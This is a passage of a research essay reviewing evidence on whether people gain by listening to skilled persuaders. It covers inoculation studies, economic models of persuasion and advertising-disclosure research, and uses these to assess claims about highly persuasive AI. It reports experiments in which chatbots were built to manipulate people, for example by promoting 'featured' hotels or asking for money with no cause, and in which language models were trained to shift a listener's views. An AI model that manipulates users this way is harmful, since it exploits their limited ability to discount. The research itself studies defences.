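Suppose people flag 60 percent of manipulative messages and 20 percent of honest ones before training, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. The table shows two possible results of training.

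| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 1.1 |
| After training that improves judgement | 75% | 20% | 1.5 |
| After training that only adds suspicion | 75% | 34% | 1.1 |

A study that showed people only manipulative messages would record the same success in both cases. But if 100 out of every 1,000 messages are manipulative, the merely suspicious group catches 15 more of them than before and wrongly rejects 126 more honest ones. That might be a good trade for someone facing a known swindler, but not for someone reading a mostly honest newspaper.

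Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham made this criticism in 2023 after reanalysing five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. When the true and false headlines were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling them apart. Players became more likely to call any headline false.

The main reply is a newer meta-analysis, which found that inoculation does improve people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable information. Van der Linden, Almog Simchon and Stephan Lewandowsky described it in 2026. Both findings could be right, since the reanalysis covered two games and inoculation takes many other forms. But van der Linden helped develop the games, so a similar result from researchers with no stake in them would be more convincing.

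### Inoculation by AI

An AI can also deliver the inoculation. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports a Caltech-led experiment with 5,432 registered American voters shortly before the 2024 presidential election. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote articles refuting rumours about either non-citizens voting or dead people remaining on the voter rolls. About a tenth of the participants read articles, and the rest talked with a chatbot that used the same material. A control group received articles or chats about voting plans and the voting rights of people with criminal convictions. Everyone then read two published articles that made the false claims.

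Inoculated voters believed the rumours 0.32 points less than the control group did, on a scale from 0 to 10. Among the 4,385 people who answered again after the election, a week or two later, the difference was 0.20. Inoculated voters also believed the other topic's rumours less, though they had read no refutation of them, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later. Trust in the national count rose by 0.16 points, but this gain was no longer detectable after the election.

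These effects are small, and some of them may not reflect resistance to persuasion. Linegar and colleagues measured belief before the refutation and after the false articles, but not in between, so the refutation may have lowered belief directly, as any correction might, without making people harder to persuade. The main measures also did not include a true report of an election error, so the wider drop in belief could reflect either better judgement or a general reluctance to believe bad news about elections.

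The chatbot had no clear advantage over the articles. In a simple version of the analysis, the articles lowered belief in the rumours by 0.66 points and the chatbot by 0.29, a borderline difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot may have done worse partly because 31 percent of the people assigned to it sent fewer than three messages. Participation was 67 percent with the chatbot that refuted rumours and 71 percent with the control chatbot. Some people may have been avoiding an argument, but they had not been warned that the chatbot was persuasive, and having to go to a separate website to talk to it gave them another reason to drop out.

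### Training people against an AI persuader

The election experiment used AI to protect people from written articles, whereas Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested whether training could protect people from a conversational AI. Their 15-minute tutorial, LLMimic, is far more involved than a one-paragraph warning about AI. Participants play a language model being trained. They predict the next word in a text, copy example answers to questions, and then choose between two acceptable answers, earning points for the one a scoring system rates higher. They also see examples of manipulation and write persuasive messages.

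The researchers had 274 American adults either complete the tutorial or watch a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots, which asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no particular cause, or recommended hotels while promoting certain "featured" ones. Participants knew any payment was imaginary. The table shows the share of people each chatbot persuaded.

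| Chatbot | After the video | After LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Charity appeal | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Request for money without a cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Hotel recommendation | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% |

The overall reduction is barely statistically significant, and none of the three is significant by itself. Fan and colleagues could not explain the reduction. The tutorial raised people's scores on a questionnaire about their understanding of AI, but those scores did not predict who would resist persuasion.

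Comparing refusals of the charity with refusals of the chatbot with no cause gives a rough measure of discernment. If refusing the chatbot with no cause counts as a hit and refusing the charity as a false alarm, the hit rate was 68 percent after the video and 74 percent after the tutorial, while the false-alarm rate was 24 percent and 31 percent. This gives a d′ of 1.16 after the video and 1.14 after the tutorial, so the tutorial apparently made people more reluctant to pay without making them more selective. The calculation is only suggestive, because the groups were small and declining to give to charity isn't really a mistake. But Fan and colleagues also concede that the tutorial built a general resistance to both legitimate and manipulative persuasion.

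They see some signs of discernment in the amounts offered. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial offered more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause than the others did. But only 11 people in each group agreed to pay that chatbot, so the evidence is weak.

The hotel results are more relevant to the refusal claim because participants could end that conversation whenever they liked. Those who had completed LLMimic spent longer on it, averaging 9.5 minutes compared with 7.0. They also rated the chatbot as more truthful and more persuasive, yet fewer of them chose the hotel it was promoting. At least in this case, people became harder to persuade but no less willing to talk to the chatbot.

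### An alternative to refusing

Like a warning, inoculation lets people keep listening at less risk, so it is an alternative to refusing. Refusing also has a drawback missing from the refusal argument. If McGuire was right, people who avoid opposing arguments stay confident but become easy to persuade when they finally meet one. This problem is worse if capable persuaders hide what they are doing, as the concealment claim holds, because people can refuse only a persuader they recognise. A policy of refusal would then fail in the cases that matter. Someone who already knows what is wrong with an argument can reject it without knowing who is making it or why.

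This protection is weakest against a persuader that adapts. Most of these experiments used a fixed text as the attack, whereas a chatbot can change its approach in response to a listener's rebuttal. The LLMimic tutorial was tested against chatbots, and they still persuaded almost half of the people who had taken it.

Inoculation also protects whatever belief its designer chooses, true or false. One of McGuire's four truisms was that everyone should have a chest X-ray each year to check for tuberculosis, advice that doctors have since abandoned.

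## When a rational listener gains from hearing a persuader: models since 1967

The refusal claim is about rational audiences, but the people in warning and inoculation experiments are not especially rational. Economists and philosophers have worked out what an ideally rational listener would do, starting from a proof that such a listener never expects to end up worse off by learning something for free.

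### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published the proof in 1967, in a three-page note in a philosophy journal. He was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about betting on a horse called Eclipse. The chance that Eclipse wins, given only that the champion jockey is riding, may differ from the chance given everything known about the race. Both numbers are correct for the evidence they use, so Ayer asked why a gambler should prefer the one based on more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces Good's argument back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

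Good imagined someone who has to choose between several acts and can first make an observation that costs nothing.

1. Without the observation, she picks the act with the highest expected payoff given her present beliefs.
2. With it, she revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule and picks the best act given the revised beliefs.
3. She could always disregard the result and pick the act from step 1, which would give her the same expected payoff as before.
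4. So looking first is at least as good on average as choosing now, and it is better if some possible result would make her prefer a different act.

In a formula:

average over possible results of (best expected payoff given that result) ≥ best expected payoff without looking

For example, a woman thinks a job offer has a 40 percent chance of suiting her. Accepting is worth 10 to her if the job suits her and −10 if it doesn't, and declining is worth 0. Accepting now has an expected value of −2, so she would decline. But she has a friend at the firm who recommends suitable jobs 80 percent of the time and unsuitable ones 30 percent of the time. The friend has a 50 percent chance of recommending this job. A recommendation would raise the chance that it suits her to 64 percent, and accepting would then be worth 2.8 on average. Without one, she would decline and get 0, so asking the friend is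 worth 1.4 on average.

Now suppose that the friend earns a bonus for every recruit and recommends 60 percent of unsuitable jobs. A recommendation then raises the chance that the job suits the woman to only 47 percent, so she turns it down whatever the friend says. The advice no longer helps her, but she is no worse off for hearing it.

This counts against the premise that a listener should expect to lose by hearing a skilled persuader. She can treat the persuader's message like any other observation, as long as she knows how often the persuader would send it if the claim were true and how often if it were false. That condition is demanding, and Good's theorem is about what the listener expects given her own beliefs, which may be wrong. If the woman doesn't know about the bonus, she will accept whenever the friend recommends the job, and she will lose 0.4 on average.

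### What a buyer can learn from silence

Persuaders seldom reveal everything they know. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who knows several facts about a product. He can withhold facts or describe them vaguely, but he can't misstate them, because either the buyer can test the product or the law forbids false advertising.

Suppose equal numbers of batteries last 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 years, and every seller has a certificate showing how long its battery lasts. If no seller showed the certificate, buyers would expect 3 years. Sellers of batteries that last 4 or 5 years would then gain by showing theirs. Buyers would now expect only 2 years from a seller who showed nothing, so the sellers of 3-year batteries would show their certificates too. The expectation would drop to 1.5 years, and the 2-year sellers would follow. Only the sellers of 1-year batteries would still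 show nothing, and buyers would infer that those batteries last 1 year.

Milgrom called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is bad, so his best response is to disclose everything that matters to her decision. She benefits from this disclosure only if she listens to him.

Milgrom's model also has an outcome that resembles the refusal claim, in which the buyer ignores the salesman and he makes only uninformative reports. Neither can gain by changing alone, because she would ignore an informative report and the reports he does make tell her nothing. Milgrom thought this outcome unnatural because it requires the buyer to ignore even a precise and relevant report, when she would do better to use it.

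Full disclosure depends on the buyer noticing when something is missing, which is easy if she expects one certificate but hard if she doesn't know how many facts there are. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he mentioned. She learns less than she would from full disclosure, but he hasn't fooled her. Ten excellent facts should impress her less if he had thousands to choose from than if he had eleven.

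### Talk that nobody can check

Unlike the salesman in Milgrom's model, many persuaders can lie. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied what economists now call cheap talk, in which an adviser knows something the listener doesn't and can send any message, true or not, without penalty.

Crawford and Sobel showed that a rational listener can often learn something from a biased adviser in this position, though only in rough terms. The adviser in effect divides the possibilities into ranges and reports which range contains the truth.

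Suppose the right amount for a client to invest could be anything from £0 to £100,000. Her adviser knows the right amount, but he earns commission and would like her to invest £10,000 more than she should. He can't credibly name an exact sum, because if she believed him he would add £10,000, and if she subtracted £10,000 he would add £20,000.

However, he can credibly tell her whether the right amount is below or above £30,000. She will then invest the middle of that range, £15,000 or £65,000. When the right amount is exactly £30,000, he would like her to invest £40,000, halfway between the two, so he doesn't mind which she hears. He would rather she heard "below" when the right amount is smaller and "above" when it is larger, so he has no reason to lie.

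If the harm from a mistake grows with the square of its size, listening to the adviser cuts the client's typical error from about £29,000 to about £18,000. She gains even though she knows he is biased and she can't check his statements. If he wanted her to overinvest by £25,000 or more, no dividing line would work and his advice would be useless to her, though hearing it would do her no harm.

The adviser's eloquence makes no difference in this model. What the client can learn depends on how far the adviser's interests differ from hers, and Crawford and Sobel found that listeners generally do better when their preferences are closer to the speaker's. This is a more precise version of the point that a gifted surgeon is worth hearing because of what surgeons usually want.

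### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked how much a persuader can gain from a fully rational listener who knows exactly what the persuader is doing. In their main example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. He must by law report the full results, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

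The judge and the prosecutor both initially believe there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no evidence, she acquits everyone and is right 70 percent of the time. If the prosecutor ran a perfect test, she would convict 30 percent of defendants and always be right.

The prosecutor can get more convictions from a flawed test. The test that gets him the most returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. For 100 defendants, the results are as follows.

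| | Result "guilty" | Result "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

Of the 60 defendants with a "guilty" result, 30 are guilty, so the chance of guilt is 50 percent, just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 of the 100 defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to produce convictions.

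If the test flagged more than 3/7 of innocent people, a "guilty" result would mean a chance of guilt below 50 percent, and the judge would acquit everyone.

The judge reaches the right verdict for the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 innocent ones she acquits, so she is right 70 percent of the time. She would be right just as often if she acquitted everyone without hearing the prosecutor, so hearing him neither helps nor harms her. The prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as a perfect test would produce.

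There is also a limit to how often he can win a conviction. Evidence may raise or lower a rational listener's belief that a defendant is guilty, but averaged over all the evidence she might see, her belief must equal the one she started with. If she starts at 30 percent and convicts only at 50 percent or more, she can convict at most 30 ÷ 50, or 60 percent, of defendants. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that no other form of communication, including one that allows lies, would win the prosecutor more convictions.

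So no persuader could talk an ideally rational listener into nearly anything, which is another reason the refusal claim applies only to people with some flaw in their reasoning.

A listener can also affect how much the persuader tells her. If the judge had a firm rule of convicting only when guilt was at least 90 percent likely, the prosecutor's best test would flag just 1 in 21 innocent defendants, and her verdicts would be correct about 97 percent of the time. In laboratory experiments that Frechette (2017) presented, senders gave more information to more demanding receivers. This is a better reason than the one Caplan gave for his advice to set a higher bar for skilled arguers. But the judge has to stick to her rule. If the prosecutor brings a case with a 60 percent chance of guilt anyway, she is more likely to be right if she convicts than if she acquits, and he may count on her to convict.

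### A judge who believes too much

Now suppose the prosecutor can lie, and he reports that every defendant is guilty. A naive judge who believes him convicts all 100 and is right about only 30. She would have been right about 70 if she had refused to hear him. An ideal judge realises that he would make the same report whatever the truth, so she ignores it and is still right about 70.

Most sources are neither perfectly honest nor wholly unreliable. Let q be the probability that the prosecutor reports the truth in a given case, and assume that he otherwise says "guilty" regardless. The naive judge is always right when he is honest and right 30 percent of the time when he isn't:

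share of correct verdicts = q + 0.3 × (1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.7q

She does better than the 70 percent she would get by refusing only if q is above 4/7, or about 57 percent.

| Chance that the prosecutor is honest | Naive judge | Judge who refuses to listen | Ideal judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 25% | 47.5% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 65% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 86% | 70% | 86% |
| 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |

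The ideal judge never does worse than the judge who refuses to listen. After a "guilty" report, she acquits if q is below 4/7 and convicts, as the naive judge does, if q is above 4/7. Believing everything a source reports is therefore a reasonable policy when the source is honest often enough. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies a similar case, where a central bank follows its official reporting rule with some probability and otherwise announces whatever the country's leader wants.

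The ideal judge's advantage depends on knowing q. A judge who thinks the prosecutor is honest 80 percent of the time, when the true figure is 30 percent, will believe his reports and be right only 51 percent of the time. Because she doesn't know the true figure, she doesn't realize that she would gain by refusing to listen.

### Persuasion that adds no facts

In all these models the persuader supplies evidence, and the listener knows how to interpret it. But a persuader can also supply the interpretation. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) analyses listeners who already know the facts and adopt whichever explanation makes those facts look most likely.

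Their example is an investor considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor initially treats every chance of success from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. The entrepreneur's chance of success was in fact the same for all five companies, so the investor should estimate a 57 percent chance that the sixth will succeed. But the entrepreneur suggests that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. This raises the estimate to 80 percent.

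The false explanation also fits the record better. The chance of exactly this sequence is 1.7 percent if nothing changed and 8.3 percent if the entrepreneur's abilities changed after the second failure. An investor who chooses the explanation that fits best will therefore choose the false one, even if he has heard both.

Even these listeners have some protection. In another example, an investor thinks that 20 percent of managed funds are good, and that good funds have high returns in a given year 75 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for bad ones. A fund with high returns last year then has a 43 percent chance of being good, and the investor wants at least 50 percent. A broker might claim that only good funds ever have high returns. But if that were true, high returns would occur at most 20 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent under the investor's own view, so the investor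 rejects the claim. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that the most favourable story the investor would accept gives the fund a 57 percent chance of being good, which is enough for the broker to make a sale.

Unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, these listeners can lose on average by hearing a persuader. They will lose if their own interpretation was correct, and may gain if it was poor. The result assumes that people don't consider how many explanations the persuader could have tried before finding one that fits, as an ideal reasoner would. Schwartzstein and Sunderam argue that this assumption is realistic, since even social scientists struggle to correct for searching through data until a pattern appears. Their main results still held when they modelled listeners as more sceptical of biased persuaders.

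Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, draws on computer science to suggest why listeners don't think of the better explanations themselves. In the paper's model, a persuader has a list of true facts and wants to report a selection that raises the listener's belief in some claim above a given level. Each fact can change the meaning of the others, so the persuader can't score them separately and pick the best. With 50 facts, there are about a quadrillion selections.

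Wojtowicz proved that this problem is NP-complete. Checking whether a given selection works is quick, but no fast method can find one in every case, assuming the standard conjecture that P and NP are different. Similarly, following a mathematical proof is much easier than discovering it. Wojtowicz's proof shows that a fast method for persuasion would also solve a well-known hard puzzle, in which one must choose from a collection of overlapping sets so that the chosen sets cover every item exactly once.

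This may explain why so many lawyers and advertisers have been employed to persuade, and why a person with access to all the same facts can still be open to persuasion. But the result is about the worst case, and Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is sometimes easy. The listener in the proof also takes the reported facts at face value, whereas Milgrom's buyer would ask why the persuader chose them. She can easily check whether the facts support the claim, but that doesn't establish that the claim is true. She may have to do a search as hard as the persuader's to find out what he left out.

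AI systems could do much of this searching. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had language models argue for claims to Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, which rated its support on a seven-point scale. In the longer exchanges, DeepSeek-R1, the strongest persuader tested, raised support by an average of 1.27 points, compared with 0.42 when Llama-3.1-8B was also the persuader. In single messages the gains were 0.23 and 0.04. Training by trial and error also made a small model considerably more persuasive. Forty-five people who checked transcripts found the listener's changes of opinion mostly reasonable. But a small language model isn't an ideal reasoner, so the experiment shows that stronger models can shift an imperfect listener's opinion further, which the ceiling in the prosecutor example doesn't rule out.

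### How well people discount in experiments

Economists have tested many of these models in the laboratory, usually by paying one person to send messages and another to act on them. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's theory. As predicted, less information got through when the players' interests were further apart. But receivers relied on the messages more than the theory implies.

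The receivers earned about as much as the theory predicts, even though this looks like gullibility. The senders had also been more informative than they should have been, so receivers lost less by trusting them than they would have with ruthless senders. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* describes the same pattern across 25 years of experiments. Senders tend to exaggerate naively by adding some amount to the true number, so receivers can work out more than the theory predicts. A persuader better at hiding the truth might exploit such receivers, but these experiments did not include one.

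Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found a clearer mistake in an experiment published in 2021. The sender saw a secret number and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. Senders earned more when receivers guessed high, and receivers earned more when they guessed accurately. By Milgrom's reasoning, receivers should have inferred from silence that the number was as low as possible. Senders kept quiet about low numbers, but receivers who heard nothing still guessed too high. Receivers became more sceptical when they got feedback after every round. Outside the laboratory, people often get no such feedback, because they may never learn what a salesman left out.

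So people discount in the right direction, but often by too little. That supports a limited version of the refusal claim, since a listener who discounts too little may do better by avoiding some sources. It doesn't show that most people would do better by avoiding most persuaders. In the prosecutor example, even a completely naive judge gains when the source is honest more than 57 percent of the time.

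### When refusing pays

Good's theorem assumes that evidence is free, that the listener interprets it correctly, that what she wants stays the same, and that her willingness to listen doesn't affect who approaches her. Refusing to listen can be rational when any of these assumptions fails.

**Listening takes time and attention.** Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge gains nothing from hearing the prosecutor, so even a little effort is a reason to refuse. But the prosecutor can give her a reason to listen by designing a more accurate test. If listening is as bad for her as losing 5 percentage points of accuracy, the test has to make her right at least 75 percent of the time. He can do this by flagging 25 of the 70 innocent defendants instead of 30. She then listens, and he gets 55 convictions rather than 60. In this case, her freedom to refuse makes the prosecutor more informative.

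**The listener can't discount correctly.** In an essay on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander says he thinks most people could be argued into almost anything by someone clever enough, and that they protect themselves by never accepting a belief that sounds weird. This rule takes no skill, but it keeps people believing whatever their friends already think, and Alexander points out that in some circles the weird belief is that astrology doesn't work. His more promising example is doctors, who often ignore exciting new studies, many of which are wrong, and wait for medical institutions to sort through them. They still learn from the evidence, but only after someone better placed has checked it.

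**The influence works on wants or emotions.** Good's theorem measures every choice against the preferences the listener has at the start. If a conversation changes those preferences, her later choices may be good by her new standards but bad by her old ones. A man who has given up gambling can know exactly how a casino's host makes money, believe nothing false, and still leave the conversation wanting to play. He can't protect himself by discounting what the host says, because the host hasn't made a claim that he could discount. DellaVigna and Gentzkow draw the same distinction between influence through information and through preferences in *Persuasion*, their survey of the evidence. This is probably the strongest argument for refusing to listen, but it depends on how the source works and applies equally to sources that aren't brilliant.

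**Refusing discourages persuaders from trying.** If a sales call costs a firm £1 and a sale earns it £50, calling is worthwhile when more than 1 person in 50 buys. A household known never to buy will get fewer calls. This works only if persuaders can see who refuses and each attempt costs them something. If a message costs a tenth of a penny, sending it is worthwhile when more than 1 person in 50,000 buys, so refusing does little to deter a persuader that can write to everyone almost for free. A reputation for never listening may also put off honest people with something useful to offer.

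### Sales resistance in animals and people

Resistance can develop without anyone calculating any of this, and in 1984 the biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins described how it could evolve. Animals benefit from predicting one another's behaviour, which Krebs and Dawkins called mind-reading. A dog bares its teeth before it bites, so a rival that notices can retreat in time. But once rivals retreat from bared teeth, a dog can drive them off without intending to bite, which is manipulation. Rivals that flee from every bluff lose food and mates, so natural selection favours more "sales resistance".

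Krebs and Dawkins expected persuaders to respond to resistance with louder and more repetitive signals, much as advertisers do. When both animals benefit from the message, they expected quiet signals that take little energy, because the receiver has no reason to resist. Their theory therefore gives only mixed support to the concealment claim. Some manipulators rely on disguise, such as the anglerfish, whose lure looks like food, but others become more conspicuous when they meet resistance.

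Dan Sperber and colleagues applied similar reasoning to human communication in 2010. People depend on what others tell them, but others sometimes have reason to mislead them. If listeners lost more than they gained on average, they would stop paying attention, and speakers would then have no reason to talk. Since people still talk and listen, Sperber and colleagues argued that people must have ways to limit the risk of being misled, such as judging whether a speaker is competent and means well. They called these ways epistemic vigilance, a term Williams also uses.

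Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. A vigilant person can rely on a doctor for years and become suspicious when the doctor starts selling vitamins. Most people do something like this without thinking, and it resembles the ideal judge's discounting more than it resembles refusal.

The argument predicts that listeners will refuse to engage when they lose on average, but the average depends heavily on which sources it includes. Small fish still approach things that look like worms because most of them are worms, so anglerfish, whose lures look like worms, survive as long as they are rare. Similarly, the naive judge still gains on average when up to three sevenths of reports come from a prosecutor who would call anyone guilty. If people treat all chatbots as one kind of source, they could keep listening to a few that manipulate them because many others give useful help.

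The adjustment also takes time. Animals evolve sales resistance over generations. People can learn much faster from experience and from one another, but only if they find out that a source has misled them. A persuader whose victims never discover their losses could keep its audience indefinitely, even if all of them would have been better off not listening.

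## Persuasion knowledge and advertising disclosure since 1994

People can learn to resist a trick without falling for it first, because they pick up ideas about how persuaders work from friends, news stories and the thousands of advertisements they have seen. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) proposed a theory of how people build this knowledge and use it when someone tries to sell them something. Most research on advertising labels starts from their theory.

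### Recognising a tactic

The model describes an encounter between a persuader and a target, each with their own aims. The target can draw on three kinds of knowledge:

- topic knowledge, such as how long a car battery usually lasts;
- agent knowledge, which is about this particular persuader, such as that the garage once overcharged a neighbour;
- persuasion knowledge, such as that garages profit from new batteries and like to mention breakdowns in winter.

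Someone who knows nothing about batteries can fall back on what they know about persuasion and about the persuader. The persuader also has knowledge of the topic and of persuasion, along with beliefs about the target. So in the persuasion knowledge model, the persuader has a simple picture of the target in every attempt at persuasion, whether or not they hide anything.

Friestad and Wright's best-known idea is the "change of meaning". Suppose a hotel barman tells a guest that she would love the boat trip round the island, and she takes this as friendly conversation. When she learns that the boat company pays him for each booking, she hears the same words as a sales pitch and may wonder whether he was being friendly at all.

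Under the model, she may still take his advice. She has her own aims, which may include going on a boat trip. She could ask him about other boats, haggle over the price, change the subject, or book the trip because it still sounds good. Friestad and Wright call all such responses coping. Walking away is also coping, so the claim that rational audiences would refuse to engage with highly persuasive AI needs a separate reason to expect people to choose that response.

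Many later researchers have expected people to cope with persuasion by resisting it. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* that coping need not mean resistance, but say researchers on hidden advertising have generally assumed that people resist an advertisement once they recognise it.

*Beyond Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2017) challenged this assumption in four studies. When a seller used a tactic that people regard as credible, those who were thinking about persuasion trusted the seller more than those who were not. According to Kellogg Insight (2017), a business school's magazine, the researchers believed that consumers learn when to trust an advertisement as well as when to doubt one. A money-back guarantee, for example, is a way to win customers, but it would ruin a firm whose products people kept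 returning, so a shopper who understands this has good reason to find the offer reassuring.

Some of the scepticism that researchers find may also come from how they prompt participants to think about persuasion. In *Priming Skepticism*, Isaac and Grayson (2020) ran three experiments with more than 2,500 participants. They compared prompts that mentioned only the bad motives behind persuasion with prompts that also mentioned good ones, and found that the two could affect scepticism differently. A warning that a source may try to manipulate people mentions only a bad motive, so people who become wary may be reacting to its wording as well as to the source's intent to persuade them.

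### Having the attention to use it

Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, asked whether customers have enough attention left to consider a salesperson's motives while they follow the pitch, think of replies and decide whether to buy. They compared customers who were mentally busy with observers who only had to watch.

When the salesperson's motive was obvious, both the busy customers and the observers took it into account. When it was less obvious, the customers, whom he was trying to influence, took it into account less than the observers did and thought him more sincere.

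This helps to explain why people can know a lot about persuasion and still not apply it. In the forewarning experiments, warnings also stopped protecting people whom the researchers kept busy before the message. A text conversation might be easier to cope with than a live salesperson, since the reader can stop and think before answering, but few people use a chatbot to examine the motives behind its answers.

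Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that when bloggers disclosed a conflict of interest, readers took the disclosure as a sign of expertise and were more persuaded as a result. The effect weakened when readers thought carefully about the disclosure. Presumably readers see a company's willingness to pay a blogger as a recommendation of the blogger until they consider what the company is paying for.

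### How often people notice a label

Much of the evidence on disclosure comes from studies of sponsored content, advertising that looks like ordinary articles, videos or posts. Regulators in Europe and the United States have introduced rules requiring labels on it, such as "This program contains product placement" on television or "#spon" on social media. Researchers have since tested warnings on chatbots' sponsored recommendations.

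People often miss these labels. In *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising*, Boerman and van Reijmersdal (2016) reviewed 21 studies and concluded that awareness of disclosures was rather low. In an experiment by Wojdynski and Evans (2016), fewer than a tenth of participants recognised a labelled article as advertising.

Even an explicit label may not be enough on its own. *Investigating the effects of sponsorship and forewarning disclosures on recipients' reactance* (2020) describes an experiment in which participants read promotional messages with or without a label, and with or without an earlier message meant to make them think about persuasion. The earlier message strengthened the label's effect on distrust and thereby on reactance. The effect was also stronger among participants who knew more about the media.

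### What labels change

Eisend and colleagues pooled 61 papers on sponsored content, with 278,791 participants. They compared people who had received a disclosure with people who had not. The table shows their average correlations converted into standard deviations, assuming equal group sizes.

| Outcome | Effect of disclosure |
|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | +0.53 |
| Understanding that it aims to persuade | +0.53 |
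| Resistance, such as scepticism or feeling deceived | +0.22 |
| Credibility of the source or message | −0.27 |
| Attitude towards the brand | −0.22 |
| Intention to buy or otherwise favour the brand | −0.05 |

Labels did much more to inform people than to change their opinion of the product. In the congestion charge example, the effect would be a little over 5 points on brand attitudes and about 1 point on intentions. The effect on intentions could be due to chance, even though almost half of the participants were in studies that measured intentions. Learning that something was an advertisement made people trust it less, but there is little sign that it made them less willing to buy.

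The label's wording affected what people learned. Labels that mentioned the aim of persuading raised people's understanding of that aim by 1.0 standard deviations, compared with 0.41 for other labels. Their effect on brand attitudes also looked larger, at −0.35 compared with −0.19, but this difference could be due to chance. Labels containing the word "advertising" made people better at recognising advertisements and barely changed credibility, whereas other labels lowered it by 0.30. Perhaps readers gave the source some credit for being plain. These comparisons are across different studies, and few results came from labels that mentioned persuasion.

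Eisend and colleagues also separated recognising an advertisement from understanding that it is meant to persuade. In their statistical model, people who recognised the advertising remembered the brand better but liked it no less, while those who understood the persuasive aim liked the brand less. If the same is true of chatbots, telling people that a source is an AI may do little to protect them unless they also realise that it is meant to persuade them. But the model relies on correlations, and part of the link may arise because people who already dislike a brand are quicker to suspect the advertiser's motives.

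Studies limited to people who had noticed the label found a larger effect on recognising advertising than other studies did (0.86 standard deviations compared with 0.43), but not a larger effect on brand attitudes. Missed labels therefore don't seem to explain why the effect on brand attitudes is small. Many people apparently notice the label, understand it, and like the product about as much as they would have anyway.

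Audiences may also be getting used to labels. The damage labels do to brand attitudes shrank by roughly 0.09 standard deviations a year, a rate that would erase the average effect in about two and a half years. The labels' effects on recognition and understanding showed no similar decline. This suggests that people can remain aware of persuasion after it stops bothering them, though a trend this steep can't continue for long, and newer studies also differed from older ones in other ways.

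The largest differences came from timing. Disclosures that appeared after the content lowered brand attitudes by 0.74 standard deviations, and all others lowered them by 0.10. Late disclosures lowered credibility by 0.93 standard deviations, and the others by 0.03. Eisend and colleagues had expected late disclosures to do more damage by activating more persuasion knowledge, but people understood the persuasive aim about equally well whenever the disclosure came. Another explanation is that people who learn the truth afterwards feel deceived.

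This gives persuaders a reason not to hide their aim. An advertiser seems to lose very little by admitting its aim at the start, but may lose a lot if its audience finds out later. The concealment claim depends on persuaders losing more by being open than by hiding, which is true of sponsored content only if the audience never finds out.

### Advisers who exaggerate after a warning

In the studies so far, the persuader's message stayed the same whether or not people received a warning, but a live adviser can change what he says. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested what happens when advisers know that their listeners are aware of a conflict of interest, using an experiment with jars of coins.

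One participant, the estimator, had to guess the value of the coins in a jar after seeing it from a distance for ten seconds. An adviser with a better view suggested a figure. The researchers paid estimators for accurate guesses. They paid some advisers for the estimator's accuracy too, but paid the others more when the estimator guessed high. Only some estimators learned about this conflict of interest.

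Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested inflated values even without disclosure. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* recounts that they inflated the values far more when the conflict was disclosed. Estimators expected some exaggeration and discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the increase.

In a hypothetical example, a jar holds £15, and an adviser with a secret conflict of interest suggests £20. The estimator takes off £2 out of ordinary caution and guesses £18. If the conflict is disclosed, the adviser suggests £25, and the estimator, now much more suspicious, takes off £5 and guesses £20. Her error has grown from £3 to £5 even though she more than doubled her discount. She would have to take off £7 to do as well as before.

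Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosure. An adviser who expects the listener to discount his advice can strategically raise his estimate to compensate. He may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect called moral licensing. Guilt need not affect an AI system's behavior, but any persuader that adjusts its message to what works could come to exaggerate strategically.

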